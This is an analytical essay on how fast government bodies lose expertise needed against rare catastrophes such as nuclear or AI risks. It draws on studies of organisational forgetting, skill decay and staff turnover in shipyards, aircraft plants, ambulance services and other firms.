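# How Fast Institutions Lose Expertise on Catastrophic Technology Risks, and How to Preserve It

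## What institutional expertise is and how it is lost

Governments and international bodies employ specialists to guard against catastrophes that technology could cause, such as nuclear war or a grave failure of advanced AI. Some work on verification, which means using inspections, monitoring or data exchange to check that a party is keeping an agreement. Others provide AI governance capacity, which is the ability of public bodies and independent evaluators to test AI systems, set rules, check compliance and respond to incidents. Institutional expertise is what such an organisation can do because of the combination of its people, routines, records and working relationships.

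A body that guards against a rare catastrophe seldom does the work it exists for. A city fire brigade finds out every week whether its crews can still put out a fire, but a team that would inspect a dismantled warhead, or help contain a dangerous AI system, may wait ten years for its first real call. In the meantime, its skills can decline while its budget and organisation chart stay the same, and nothing shows whether it could still do the job. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing organizational forgetting in a crisis context*, describes the same problem in emergency management, where an organisation may have to retain the lessons of one crisis for years or even decades before it needs them in a similar one.

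### Where expertise sits

Much of an institution's expertise is held by its staff. Broekema argues that crisis organisations in particular keep most of their lessons in the memories of staff who lived through earlier crises. Some expertise is also held in routines, such as the checklist for admitting inspectors to a site or the order in which a duty officer rings other agencies at night. A good routine stays in use after the person who devised it has left. *When does employee turnover matter?* (Hong, 2025) uses data on US federal IT projects to propose a theory that departures disrupt work less when task knowledge is held in centralised structures and standard procedures.

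Records last longest and are the easiest to copy, but they are less dependable than they look. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, listed four ways they fail: nobody made the record, it was made but later lost, it exists but nobody can get at it quickly, or it is easy to reach but nobody thinks to look. In *Institutional Amnesia*, Pollitt (2000) reports that a senior European Commission official told him the Commission had plenty of archived analyses of its past programmes, but staff had no time to read them and, with senior people constantly moving on, some did not know the archives existed.

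Expertise also depends on having both equipment, such as radiation detectors and secure computing clusters, and people who can run it, since neither is much use without the other. It depends too on relationships with counterparts, which means knowing whom to call in a foreign ministry or a company laboratory and having that person answer. Some of an agency's memory is therefore held outside the agency. Pollitt cites research on Oftel, then the British telecommunications regulator, where staff turned over so fast that outside consultants were sometimes the best substitute for an institutional memory. The political scientist Alastair Stark, writing in Policy Quarterly's *Public administration* (2024), also counts outside organisations among the places where policy memory is held, provided officials can still reach them.

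Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and have not written down, or cannot easily write down. An inspector who has walked through forty chemical plants might notice at the next one that a pipe is newer than the pipes around it and that her guide is hurrying the party past it. She could not have listed these signs in a manual beforehand, and a colleague who had read every manual but without her experience would miss them. Broekema adds that people are often unaware of what they know, so asking them to write it all down before they retire recovers only part of it.

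An organisation can also keep a routine but forget the reason for it. This may do no harm while events follow the plan. But real emergencies rarely match the plan exactly, and staff who no longer know why a protocol exists are less able to judge which steps they can safely change.

### Four routes of loss

Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's knowledge over time, whatever the cause. This broad definition is more useful for catastrophic risks than Broekema's, which covers only unintended loss, because a government may close an office on purpose without considering the knowledge it will lose. Organisations lose knowledge in four ways, and disuse affects each differently.

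Skill decay is the fading of a person's ability through lack of practice. Medical researchers have measured it most carefully. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners tested a year after their course had kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in rated quality, though the figure for errors is very uncertain. The pace varies with the task. A systematic review, *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters holds for about a year. Another review, *Surgery and technical skill decay*, found no single time frame even within keyhole surgery; the shortest interval it reports is 11 weeks, for medical students attempting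 the harder tasks. Most of these subjects were novices, and a veteran inspector's skills probably fade more slowly. But these intervals are measured in months, and a catastrophe-response team may go years without using its skills.

Turnover loss is the knowledge an organisation loses when the people who hold it leave. It happens in busy offices as well as idle ones. In the British civil service, departments lost between 10% and 45% of their senior officials in 2016–17, according to Institute for Government figures reported by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). Disuse makes the loss worse, because specialists with little to do look for work elsewhere and managers under pressure to save money do not refill their posts. Career incentives can also encourage turnover. Pollitt found that ambitious Commission officials expected to move every three years or so, and that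 a reputation for deep expertise in one subject was as likely to block a promotion as to help it. Tacit knowledge is affected most, because people's judgement leaves with them even though their files remain.

Abolishing or reorganising a unit can destroy in a week expertise that turnover would take years to erode. Broekema's explanation is that teams hold large and complex lessons jointly, so scattering a team loses those lessons even if every member stays in government service. Disuse also makes this more likely, because a unit that has had no recent emergency is easy to cut to save money. The United States closed its separate arms control agency in 1999, less than a decade after the Cold War ended. In a smaller British case, described by Allott (2025) in the magazine *Civil Service World*, the coalition government's austerity measures broke up a cross-government team of policy experts at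 the Department of Health in 2011. One member, Kathy Melling, spent her last weeks archiving the team's material. Allott reports her as saying that the work would have been lost had she not also left people her personal email address.

Cuts like these can happen without a hostile minister. Stark observes in Policy Quarterly that public inquiries into disasters almost always recommend better coordination between agencies. The agencies do coordinate better for a while, but this takes money and staff time, and they put in less effort as memory of the disaster fades. The next inquiry then makes the same recommendation.

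Obsolescence is a different kind of loss, in which an organisation still holds knowledge that no longer fits the technology or the problem. It happens whether or not anyone uses the knowledge. An evaluation team might rehearse its tests every week and keep all its staff, yet find that it has become excellent at testing a kind of AI system that nobody builds any more. Drills do not fix this and may hide it. Pollitt noticed a related paradox, that public bodies which lose touch with their past also cling to procedures that no longer serve them.

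### Measuring the loss

To compare one body with another, an analyst needs to put these losses on a common scale. Economists who study learning in firms do it with a knowledge stock: an organisation's accumulated experience, with older experience discounted for what the organisation has since lost. The stock changes from one period to the next by a simple rule:

stock now = retention rate × previous stock + new experience

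The retention rate is the share of the stock that survives a given period, such as a month or a year. The depreciation rate is the share lost in the same period, or one minus the retention rate. If no new experience comes in, the last term is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every period, so that after *n* periods the share left is the retention rate raised to the power *n*. The half-life is the time in which half the stock disappears if nothing is added. Setting the share left equal to one half and solving for the time gives

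half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(retention rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the answer comes out in whatever period the rate uses.

Take a retention rate of 96% a month, a figure from a study of aircraft production. Over a year that is 0.96 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.61, so 61% of the stock survives. The half-life is −0.693 divided by −0.0408, which is about 17 months. Small differences in the monthly rate grow large over the sort of gap that matters for rare catastrophes:

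| Kept each month | Kept after one year | Kept after five years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 55% | 69 months |
| 98% | 78% | 30% | 34 months |
| 96% | 61% | 9% | 17 months |
| 90% | 28% | 0.2% | 7 months |

If two organisations' monthly rates of loss differ by three percentage points, one can still have more than half its expertise after five idle years while the other has less than a tenth. Estimates of how much expertise remains therefore depend heavily on the rate chosen.

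The same rule limits how much expertise an active organisation can build up. Suppose an organisation gains one unit of experience every month and keeps 96% of its existing stock. The stock grows until the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, which happens at 25 units, since 4% of 25 is one. After eight years the organisation is already within about 2% of that ceiling. A thirty-year-old organisation would then know hardly more than an eight-year-old one, so age would be poor evidence of expertise. Broekema calls this balance a "learning-forgetting equilibrium" and argues that lessons pile up almost as if nothing were lost when crises are frequent and retention is good, but that an organisation can lose everything it learned from one crisis before the next arrives if crises are rare and retention is poor.

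A constant rate is a simplification that suits the gradual routes of loss better than the sudden one, reorganisation. A reorganisation is more naturally treated as a single loss that multiplies the stock of expertise by the share that survives, after which the ordinary rate resumes. Obsolescence also fits a constant rate poorly, because a new generation of technology may devalue much knowledge at once and then leave the rest unaffected for years.

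### Institutional amnesia

Researchers who study government have worked on this problem for a quarter of a century, calling it "institutional amnesia". Pollitt, whose article did much to start the discussion, used the term for the declining ability and willingness of public institutions to use relevant past experience. Governments forget which reforms they have already tried, why their procedures look as they do, and what their long-serving staff know. Pollitt blamed constant restructuring, the move of records from paper to one kind of software after another, the decline of permanent careers, and a management fashion for treating the past as irrelevant. Stark (2019), in *Explaining institutional amnesia in government*, tested a broader set of explanations in 100 interviews across Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Each national case centred on a public inquiry into a crisis,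 according to *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a research brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. Stark's explanations were organisational churn, limited capacity to absorb knowledge, deliberate decisions to forget, and the quality of the stories officials tell about the past. Stark, Gajurel and colleagues (2026), in *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, go further in this direction and look for memory loss in the culture and relationships of public services.

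Scholars disagree about how much the loss of institutional expertise matters and what to do about it. Stark points out that some forgetting is healthy because it frees an agency from failed habits. Stark also notes that officials who move between posts spread knowledge across government, although the office they leave loses it. In the talk that CSaP reports, the political scientist Dennis Grube objected that Pollitt's diagnosis seems to recommend a return to the old civil service, which is hardly a practical remedy.

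The evidence is mostly qualitative. Pollitt conceded that the full extent of the problem "cannot be accurately estimated", and Stark holds that memory cannot be quantified at all. That is a fair objection to claims to have measured what an agency knows, but it has less force against inferring the loss from performance. Studies of firms do this by finding the retention rate that best fits changes in output or cost. Some related quantitative evidence exists for government. *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* (2025) used payroll data from 45 US states to examine how health departments handled the 2021 COVID vaccination campaign, the kind of rare and extraordinary task that matters here. Recent turnover predicted performance better than the retention of long-serving staff did. This is a reason not to assume that a few veterans will carry an agency through, but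 the study covers a single emergency and gives no yearly rate of loss.

Research on government explains much about why expertise disappears but very little about how fast. An estimate of the speed therefore has to start from a rate measured in firms. The next steps are to adjust that rate for turnover in the kind of body being studied and to check the result against a case whose outcome is known. Arms control after the Cold War is the obvious candidate. If the estimate fits that case, it can be applied to the AI governance bodies that exist in 2026. The choice of remedies comes last because it depends on which route to losing expertise does the most damage. A body that is losing its experts needs different help from one whose experts have stayed while the technology changed.

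## Choosing a rate of forgetting from studies of firms

Most measurements of organisational forgetting come from firms that do the same job many times and record the cost each time. Published rates range from almost total loss within a year to no loss, and which one to use depends on how researchers estimated each.

### Inferring forgetting from production records

The method starts from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to accept a rule of thumb that each doubling of total output cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%. The usual formula is

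hours per unit = A × E^(−b)

where A is the labour that the first unit takes, E is experience, and b sets how steeply the hours fall. Doubling E multiplies the hours by 2^(−b), so a saving of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

In Wright's version, E is the total number of aircraft the factory has ever built, so one finished ten years ago counts as much as one finished last month. To test for forgetting, a researcher replaces this total with a knowledge stock that loses a fixed share every month. The researcher tries different retention rates, uses the production record to calculate the monthly stock under each one, and checks how well it predicts the hours the factory actually used. The rate that predicts best is the estimate, and an estimate of 100% would mean the factory forgot nothing.

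This method doesn't work when production is steady. If a factory turns out one aircraft a month for years, the hours per aircraft drop quickly and then level off. That could mean that the workforce learned slowly and kept what it learned, or that it learned fast and kept losing part of it. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard 2000) gives the example of a production record that would fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. Only a drop in output can distinguish the two explanations. Without forgetting, experience is a running total that can never shrink, so the hours per aircraft should not rise in a slump. If they do rise, the size of the rise indicates how fast experience is being lost. Governments tend to order military aircraft in smooth batches, so decades of military data gave economists a good deal of evidence about learning but very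 little about forgetting.

Uneven output has a drawback too, because firms choose how much to make. If production goes badly for some unrelated reason, aircraft cost more and the firm may sell fewer of them, so low output is then a result of high costs. Benkard dealt with this by relying on changes in output attributable to outside forces, such as world economic growth and the price of oil.

An estimate made this way combines every cause of loss across the whole organisation. Researchers can't tell from the hours spent on an aircraft whether a riveter was out of practice or had resigned.

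### Liberty ships

The most studied case is the Liberty programme of the Second World War, in which American yards built 2,580 cargo ships of one type. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, reviews this research. Labour per ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who introduced the concept of organisational forgetting in a 1990 article, used data from 13 of the yards. They estimated that only 3.2% of a yard's knowledge stock would survive a year, a retention rate of about 75% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for three months would lose more than half of its knowledge.

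The economist Peter Thompson returned to the wartime records in the US National Archives and found that the standard data omitted a lot. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) shows that estimates of learning change when they account for the yards' investment in equipment, and that the yards built faster partly by lowering the ships' quality. A model that misses these causes of the fall in labor hours per ship is likely to be wrong about why hours rose, too. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) re-estimates forgetting, allowing for the changing mix of ships and trying several forms of the learning curve. The new rates are much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

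*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, quotes a more definite figure from the writer Hidalgo, who credits Thompson with a loss of 3–6% a month and infers that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. The inference holds only at the fast end of the range, since a loss of 6% a month gives a half-life of 11 months but a loss of 3% gives 23. The abstract of Thompson's 2007 article does not include this range, and it leaves open the possibility that the yards forgot nothing. The range may come from some of the versions of the learning curve that Thompson tried, but it is second-hand and should not be used in planning as if it were the article's conclusion.

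Studies of the same ships have therefore put yearly retention at 3% and at possibly 100%. Most of the difference seems to come from better records and more careful controls, which is a reason to be wary of any very fast rate of forgetting based on thin data.

### The Lockheed L-1011

Benkard's own case suits the method better. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, in a volatile market, and its output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. The company gave Benkard the direct labour hours for each aircraft, complete for 238 of them. The hours per aircraft fell as usual until the 112th, built in the fifth year of production. It took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, even though Lockheed's total experience was still growing, and reached a second peak at the 181st aircraft in March 1980.

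An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well, but over the whole run it leaves roughly 45% of the variation in hours unexplained. When Benkard allowed old experience to fade in the model, the unexplained share fell to about 9%, and the best-fitting retention rate was 95.2% a month. When the model also allowed for a change of design during the run, the retention rate rose to 96.0%. The earlier illustration of the half-life formula used this 96% rate, which is equivalent to retaining 61% a year.

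The 96% estimate has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, but the choice of model makes a bigger difference. Across the five versions of the forgetting model that Benkard reports, monthly retention ranges from 94.6% to 96.0%, or from 51% to 61% a year. The 96% estimate implies the slowest forgetting of the five. Benkard had good reason to prefer it, though, because a model that ignores the design change attributes to forgetting the costs that the new design caused.

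Performance falls by a smaller proportion than the stock does. With Benkard's estimate for b of 0.63, losing 39% of the stock raises the hours per aircraft by about 36%, so output per hour falls by roughly a quarter. But if the formula held for five years without building anything, the hours would multiply by more than four, and the workforce would be most of the way back to where it began.

Benkard points to the union contract to explain why an experienced manufacturer like Lockheed forgot so quickly. When Lockheed cut jobs, senior workers could displace junior ones, and when it hired, existing staff had first claim on the better posts, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Output was also so low that workers rarely repeated some tasks, and a single assembly could occupy them for four weeks. Obsolescence probably played little part, because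 Lockheed hardly changed its production process once the line was running. Executives in the industry told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could reduce productivity by disrupting workers' routines. When Lockheed moved production of a different aircraft, the P-3 naval patrol plane, to another site in the middle of a run, the results were disastrous, but a second move, made between two runs, did little harm.

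The L-1011 also gives a rare estimate of how much experience carries over from one product to a similar one. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors, and a different galley and cargo hold. The same plants built both versions, and in the later years the same workers built them on a single line. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience with one version counted towards the other. The first -500 needed about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. If Lockheed had gone on to build the two in equal numbers, each aircraft would have taken about 11% more hours than on a line with only one model.

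The carry-over figure is less certain than the retention rate. Benkard's estimates range from 70% to 79%, and the margin of error for one of them includes complete carry-over. Benkard treats the figure as an upper limit for transfers between entirely different aircraft, which seems right.

Carry-over matters to any institution that does related work in its quiet years. Under Benkard's formula, a production line that built only the sister model would level off at 70% of the stock of experience it would have had from building the original at the same pace. Similarly, an inspectorate that spent ten years on a neighbouring treaty would keep some of its expertise, but it would not be at full strength when it was needed for its own treaty. Inspecting a chemical plant and auditing a data centre also have less in common than building two TriStar models, so 70% is a generous estimate of how much the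 inspectorate would keep.

### Whether the forgetting is real

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think that researchers have mistaken other production problems for forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, and knew what could disrupt an assembly line. Parts may arrive late, workers may strike, and an airline with a grounded aircraft may insist on taking a replacement part from an unfinished one. When a firm is raising output after a slump, such disruptions can increase costs, and researchers who leave them out will attribute the whole increase to lost knowledge. Their paper, *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* (2012), tries to measure how much forgetting remains once the model includes these disruptions.

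Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that part of their evidence comes from strikes. During a strike the assembly workers get no practice, but supervisors and managers stay and take their places. Costs on both the MD-80 and the L-1011 rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then soon returned to their usual level. The three economists also built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. It matched the real costs closely, including a cost increase during a period of rising output that others would have attributed to forgetting. They had no data on shortages for the L-1011, so they used a stand-in measure. With that measure, forgetting played "a much smaller role" than in earlier work, though they did not conclude that it was zero.

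Benkard had already tested several rival explanations for the L-1011:

- **The strike.** Lockheed's machinists stopped work in the last three months of 1977, when the company was building roughly its 148th to 150th aircraft. The hours peaked more than two years later. Adding the strike to the model made no real difference.
- **The cost of changing pace.** Speeding up the line seemed to raise the hours a little, but the effect vanished once the model included forgetting.
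- **Surplus workers.** If Lockheed had kept idle staff on the payroll through the slump, the hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest. They peaked when output was high again.
- **Two models at once.** Building both versions together explained some of the rise, but not why the -500 took more and more labour for two years after its introduction.
- **Input prices.** Wages and the prices of oil and aluminium added nothing once forgetting was in the model.

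This list does not include parts shortages, the main point of the objection by Kleiner and colleagues. Newspapers at the time reported that Lockheed had great difficulty raising production after 1978, when shortages would have hurt most. Benkard's checks therefore leave this objection unresolved, and some of the forgetting in the L-1011 estimate may instead be the effect of late deliveries.

The L-1011 strike is weak evidence about the rate of forgetting, because in Benkard's model the stock of experience shrinks by 4% every month whether or not anyone is on strike. A strike only stops the line from adding new experience, and in the slump of 1977 three months of production would have added a handful of aircraft at most. The MD-80 strike is harder to reconcile with that rate, because costs soon went back to normal. If the MD-80 line had been running steadily with a retention rate of 96% a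 month, a three-month stoppage would have cut the stock by about 12% and raised the hours per aircraft by about 8%, and half of the shortfall in the stock would have remained 17 months later.

But both sides could be largely right. After a strike, the same people return to the same jobs, whereas after its slump Lockheed had different people, or the same people in different jobs. If most organisational forgetting comes from turnover, a strike should do little harm and layoffs should do a lot. Benkard had no employment records to test this, so it remains a conjecture. It matters for public bodies because it would mean that a team can go through a quiet year and lose little expertise, as long as its members stay together.

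### Shops, suppliers and professional firms

Evidence from outside heavy manufacturing is just as divided. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but that experience was quickly lost. Benkard puts the retention rates in this study and the Liberty ship study at 75–85% a month, which would leave 3–14% after a year. The pizza data were weekly, however. If the rate is also weekly, a store would lose around half of its knowledge or more in a month and have almost none left after a year. In the working-paper version, Epple, Argote and Darr (1995) report that stores with the same owner learned from each other, but stores with different owners did not.

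Bongers's own estimate, for US fighter aircraft, implies forgetting that is nearly as fast. It uses the price the Pentagon paid each year for the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet between 1997 and 2013, and finds that only 7.2% of the experience survived from one year to the next. There is good reason to doubt this, because with so little carried forward, the knowledge stock is almost the same as the current year's production, and the model can hardly separate forgetting from the ordinary savings of making more aircraft at a time. Bongers also tried a model in which learning is permanent and the yearly production rate affects the price, and it fits the Super Hornet data slightly better than the model with forgetting.

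The results for the other two fighters are even weaker. For the F-22, the best-fitting retention rate was 251%, which is impossible, with an enormous margin of error. For the F-35, it was 18%, with a range from zero to nearly 50%. Neither figure can be distinguished from zero. A simple explanation is that nine or ten yearly prices are too few to estimate a rate, but Bongers takes this as a sign that all the experience disappeared within a year.

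A study of car-part suppliers found a slower and more believable rate. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of one car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from everyday experience and more than 13% of the gains from deliberate improvement projects. At those rates, half of the gains would be gone in about four and five years respectively. These figures measure lost quality, while the aircraft figures measure the loss of a knowledge stock, so the two are not strictly comparable. For an expert body, though, the quality of the work is closer to what matters than the labour that went into it.

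This study also found that gains the suppliers had built into their technology faded more slowly than gains that depended on routines or particular people. Improvements to the production process wore off, but improvements in quality assurance, the checks that catch faults, did not. We can only guess why the checks lasted. Perhaps people have to repeat a check once it is in place, whereas a better way of working survives only if they remember to use it.

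The setting closest to government expertise had the least forgetting. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) used seven years of project records from an architectural engineering firm. The firm improved with experience, and improved faster as its experience grew, with "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". Its work resembles that of an agency of specialists in some ways, since trained professionals handle a series of projects, no two quite alike. However, the study covers a single firm that had projects to work on, so it doesn't show how well the firm would perform after five years without a client. If the firm's workload was fairly even, forgetting would also have been hard to detect, as it is in a factory with steady output.

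### The estimates side by side

The table runs from the fastest loss to the slowest.

| Study | Setting | Kept after one year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 3% | 2 months |
| Darr and colleagues | Pizza stores | 3–14%, or almost nothing if the rate is weekly | 2–4 months, or a few weeks |
| Bongers | Super Hornet fighters | 7% | 3 months |
| *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, citing Thompson second-hand | Liberty ships | 48–69% | 11–23 months |
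| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | 61% (51–61% across versions) | 17 months (12–17) |
| Agrawal and Muthulingam | Car-parts suppliers, everyday experience | under 84% of quality gains | under 4 years |
| Agrawal and Muthulingam | Car-parts suppliers, improvement projects | under 87% of quality gains | under 5 years |
| Boone and colleagues | Architectural engineering | close to 100% | too long to measure |
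| Thompson | Liberty ships | possibly 100% | possibly none |

Kleiner and colleagues have no row because their published conclusion is a comparison: for airliners, the loss is well below what Benkard found.

The three fastest estimates can be set aside. Thompson's archival work casts doubt on the first, and the Super Hornet figure may not measure forgetting at all. The pizza-store estimate may well be sound, but a pizza store has little in common with a verification agency.

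### Which rate suits expert policy work

Benkard noticed that the industries in which researchers had found forgetting by 2000 shared three traits. They used a lot of labour, individual workers did most of the learning, and staff turned over quickly. Expert policy bodies nearly always have the first two traits. Their turnover varies widely, which probably determines whether a particular body is more like the architects or more like Lockheed.

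A regulator with a stable staff and regular casework resembles the architectural firm, and may lose too little expertise from one year to the next for anyone to notice. A treaty body that loses its specialists during a long quiet period and then has to recruit quickly is more like the L-1011 program. The treaty body and the program both rely on tasks that people seldom repeat, and both do worse when work returns after the people who knew how to do it have left.

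For a body that now has little of its main work to do, a sensible starting assumption is that it keeps about 85% of its knowledge stock each year, or 61% if it forgets quickly. The 85% figure comes from the study of car-parts suppliers, which covers far more organisations than any of the others, measures quality, and gives a result between that for the L-1011 and those of the studies that found almost no loss. Car-parts suppliers are an odd model for a ministry, though. After five years, 44% of the stock remains at the higher rate and less than a tenth at the lower. Readers who accept Kleiner and colleagues' argument have reason to favour 85%, or a higher figure if the staff are staying. No study has measured the rate in an idle public body, so this range rests on a judgement about which firms make the best comparison.

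The rates measured at firms already include the effect of staff turnover. Lockheed's 61% reflects a workforce in which a single vacancy could move ten people. An analyst who takes that rate and then subtracts a further share for staff departures will count some of the loss twice.

Laboratory evidence gives modest support to a proportional rule of this kind. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid people to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus for four to eight hours, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how fast they had first learned. People forgot much of tasks that consist of a sequence of steps, such as operating a computer, but perhaps nothing of tasks that call for continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. Much of what an inspector or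 an incident team does is a sequence of steps. However, the experiment had only 31 usable subjects and gaps of less than four months, so it is weak evidence about forgetting over decades.

### Output per hour and judgement in a crisis

These rates all describe work that an organisation does often and can count. Judgement in a rare emergency is different, and a productivity figure could overstate or understate how fast it is lost.

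An institution can keep working at the same speed while its judgement declines. The Liberty shipyards built ships faster partly by building them less well, and anyone measuring only labour hours would have counted that as learning. Similarly, an office of capable newcomers might produce as many briefings as the veterans did, and on time, but fail to recognise a report that should have alarmed them. The office's output would not reveal this weakness, because no such report arrives in a normal year.

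People can also keep their judgement after they have slowed down. Much of the extra labour at Lockheed went on retraining people for manual tasks, and the hours per aircraft do not show whether its senior engineers had become worse at spotting a dangerous flaw. A former negotiator may fumble with new reporting software after ten years away and still know when the other side is bluffing. If so, rates from factories exaggerate how fast the most important expertise is lost.

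A model in which the knowledge stock shrinks by a small percentage every month can also miss sudden losses of ability. The ability to handle a crisis may depend on one person who understands an old warhead design, or on one official whose calls a foreign laboratory will answer. When that person retires, the stock might fall by 2% and the chance of a competent response by half.

Factories can also recover by doing more of the work. Lockheed's first TriStar took about six times as much labour as its best one, and the company could tolerate this because it had many more to build. A team that responds to catastrophes may face only one, and the first few days could settle the outcome.

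## Adjusting the rate for turnover and for the life of agencies

A retention rate measured in a firm includes the effect of that firm's staff turnover, which may be much higher or lower than an agency's. To adjust for the difference, an analyst needs to know how much knowledge an organisation loses when people leave and how much fades while they stay. Data on total output can't separate the two losses because they don't identify who did the work. David and Brachet (2011) separated them in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* by using ambulance records that identify the paramedic on every run.

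### What stayers keep and leavers take

The economists David and Brachet studied emergency calls in Mississippi for injuries such as those from car crashes, falls and gunshots. They compiled the paramedics' work histories from about 613,000 runs between 1991 and 2005. For runs from 2001 onwards, they measured performance by the time from the crew's alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest free crew, so veterans and novices get much the same mix of cases. As a check, they repeated the analysis on the time dispatchers took to alert a crew, which paramedics can't affect, and found no learning or forgetting.

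In their model, a company's knowledge stock has three parts. Paramedics who stay keep a share λ of their past experience from one quarter to the next, and their latest runs count in full. The experience of paramedics who have left still counts for something, perhaps because they trained colleagues, but only a share γ of it survives each quarter. Newcomers' runs count at a rate μ, where a value of one means that a newcomer's run adds as much to the stock as a veteran's. Put together:

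company's stock = λ × stayers' past experience + stayers' new runs + γ × leavers' past experience + μ × newcomers' runs

Economists without individual records have to assume that λ equals γ and that μ equals one, which means they treat the experience of someone who resigned last year as if that person were still at work.

Under those assumptions, the ambulance companies kept about 70% of their stock of experience each quarter, which leaves roughly 25% after a year. When David and Brachet separated stayers from leavers, they found that the companies kept 77.1% of stayers' experience each quarter but only 36.9% of leavers'. Skill decay therefore removed 22.9% of experience per quarter, and a departure removed a further 40.2 percentage points, nearly twice as much. After a year, a company would still have 35% of a stayer's original experience but only 2% of a leaver's. The estimate of μ was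 too imprecise to show whether newcomers' runs were worth less than veterans'.

David and Brachet attribute about 62% of organisational forgetting to turnover, but this figure describes a company replacing an average paramedic with a complete novice. The departure causes 62% of the resulting loss, and the rest of the lost expertise would have faded anyway. The figure can't be turnover's share of every company's yearly loss, because a company that nobody left would lose nothing to turnover. The company-wide rate of 70% is a weighted average of the rates for stayers and leavers, and it implies a weight of only about 18% on leavers' experience. On that weighting, skill decay would cause about three-quarters of the loss in an ordinary quarter. Turnover causes a large loss for each person who leaves, but its total effect depends on how many leave and how much they knew.

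Ordinary personnel statistics are a poor guide to lost experience, because two companies can report the same turnover when one has lost a veteran and the other a recent recruit. When David and Brachet added hiring and departure rates to their model, the estimates hardly changed.

### Why ambulances may exaggerate the loss for analysts

Most of what paramedics learn on the job stays with them. Crews work alone, and managers can't assign the hardest cases to the best people because the nearest crew has to go. Analysts, by contrast, leave drafts, data and correspondence that a successor can read, and colleagues who argued over a report will remember some of the reasoning. David and Brachet warn against applying their results to work people produce jointly. A trauma protocol also involves more fixed sequences of steps, which people forget fastest, than a judgement about a foreign weapons programme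 does.

As with the airliners, performance falls by much less than the stock of experience. Based on the results for individual paramedics, one who attended no trauma calls for a year would keep only about a quarter of their stock. Yet the fitted learning curve implies that their next run would take about 5% longer, an increase of just under two minutes. In a separate estimate, each idle day adds about one second, which would come to six minutes over a year if the trend continued that long. Either delay could matter to a badly injured patient, but neither means that the paramedic has lost three-quarters of their ability.

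Doing related work may not preserve an institution's expertise. Paramedics' experience with medical emergencies such as strokes and cardiac arrests had no measurable effect on their speed with trauma patients, even though they used the same vehicles and some of the same techniques for both. The carry-over between two versions of an airliner was higher, at 70%.

### How quickly individuals forget

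The standard reference on individual skill decay is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. According to the online essay *Forgetting*, its main results are that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and that they lose less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones. The second result is a reason for caution about the argument that analysts forget more slowly than paramedics, because although analysts have better records, their own skills may decay faster.

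A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedures that involve some physical movement. Without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained from training in about 6.5 months, and half the speed in about 13 months. The ambulance study measured only speed, so it would not have detected a loss of accuracy. An inspection team that has not practised for a year might complete its checklist at a reasonable pace but make many more mistakes than it used to.

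The timing is less regular in workplaces. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from 35 manuscripts and found a moderate average loss, with almost none of it within the first day. After that, losses were moderate to large but had no clear linear relationship to the time elapsed. A constant monthly rate therefore describes one person's forgetting only roughly, and works better as an average over a whole team with many different skills.

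### Sudden changes of staff

Turnover can also reduce performance even when nobody experienced has left. In *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, López and Suñé recorded who worked each of 225 shifts between April 2005 and May 2006 on a line where workers cut salted codfish with mechanical saws. The company relied on permanent staff for most of the year but brought in inexperienced temporary workers at the seasonal peak. Equipment, layout, products and supervisors stayed the same.

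Before the peak, the line ran at more than 120% of the company's standard pace. It fell to about 80% with the temporary workers and recovered after most of them had left. Efficiency dropped each time a new temporary worker joined. "Dilution" is a better word for this than López and Suñé's "forgetting", because the permanent workers still knew how to cut fish and only the average experience on the line had fallen. The saws probably increased the effect, because beginners worked slowly for fear of injury.

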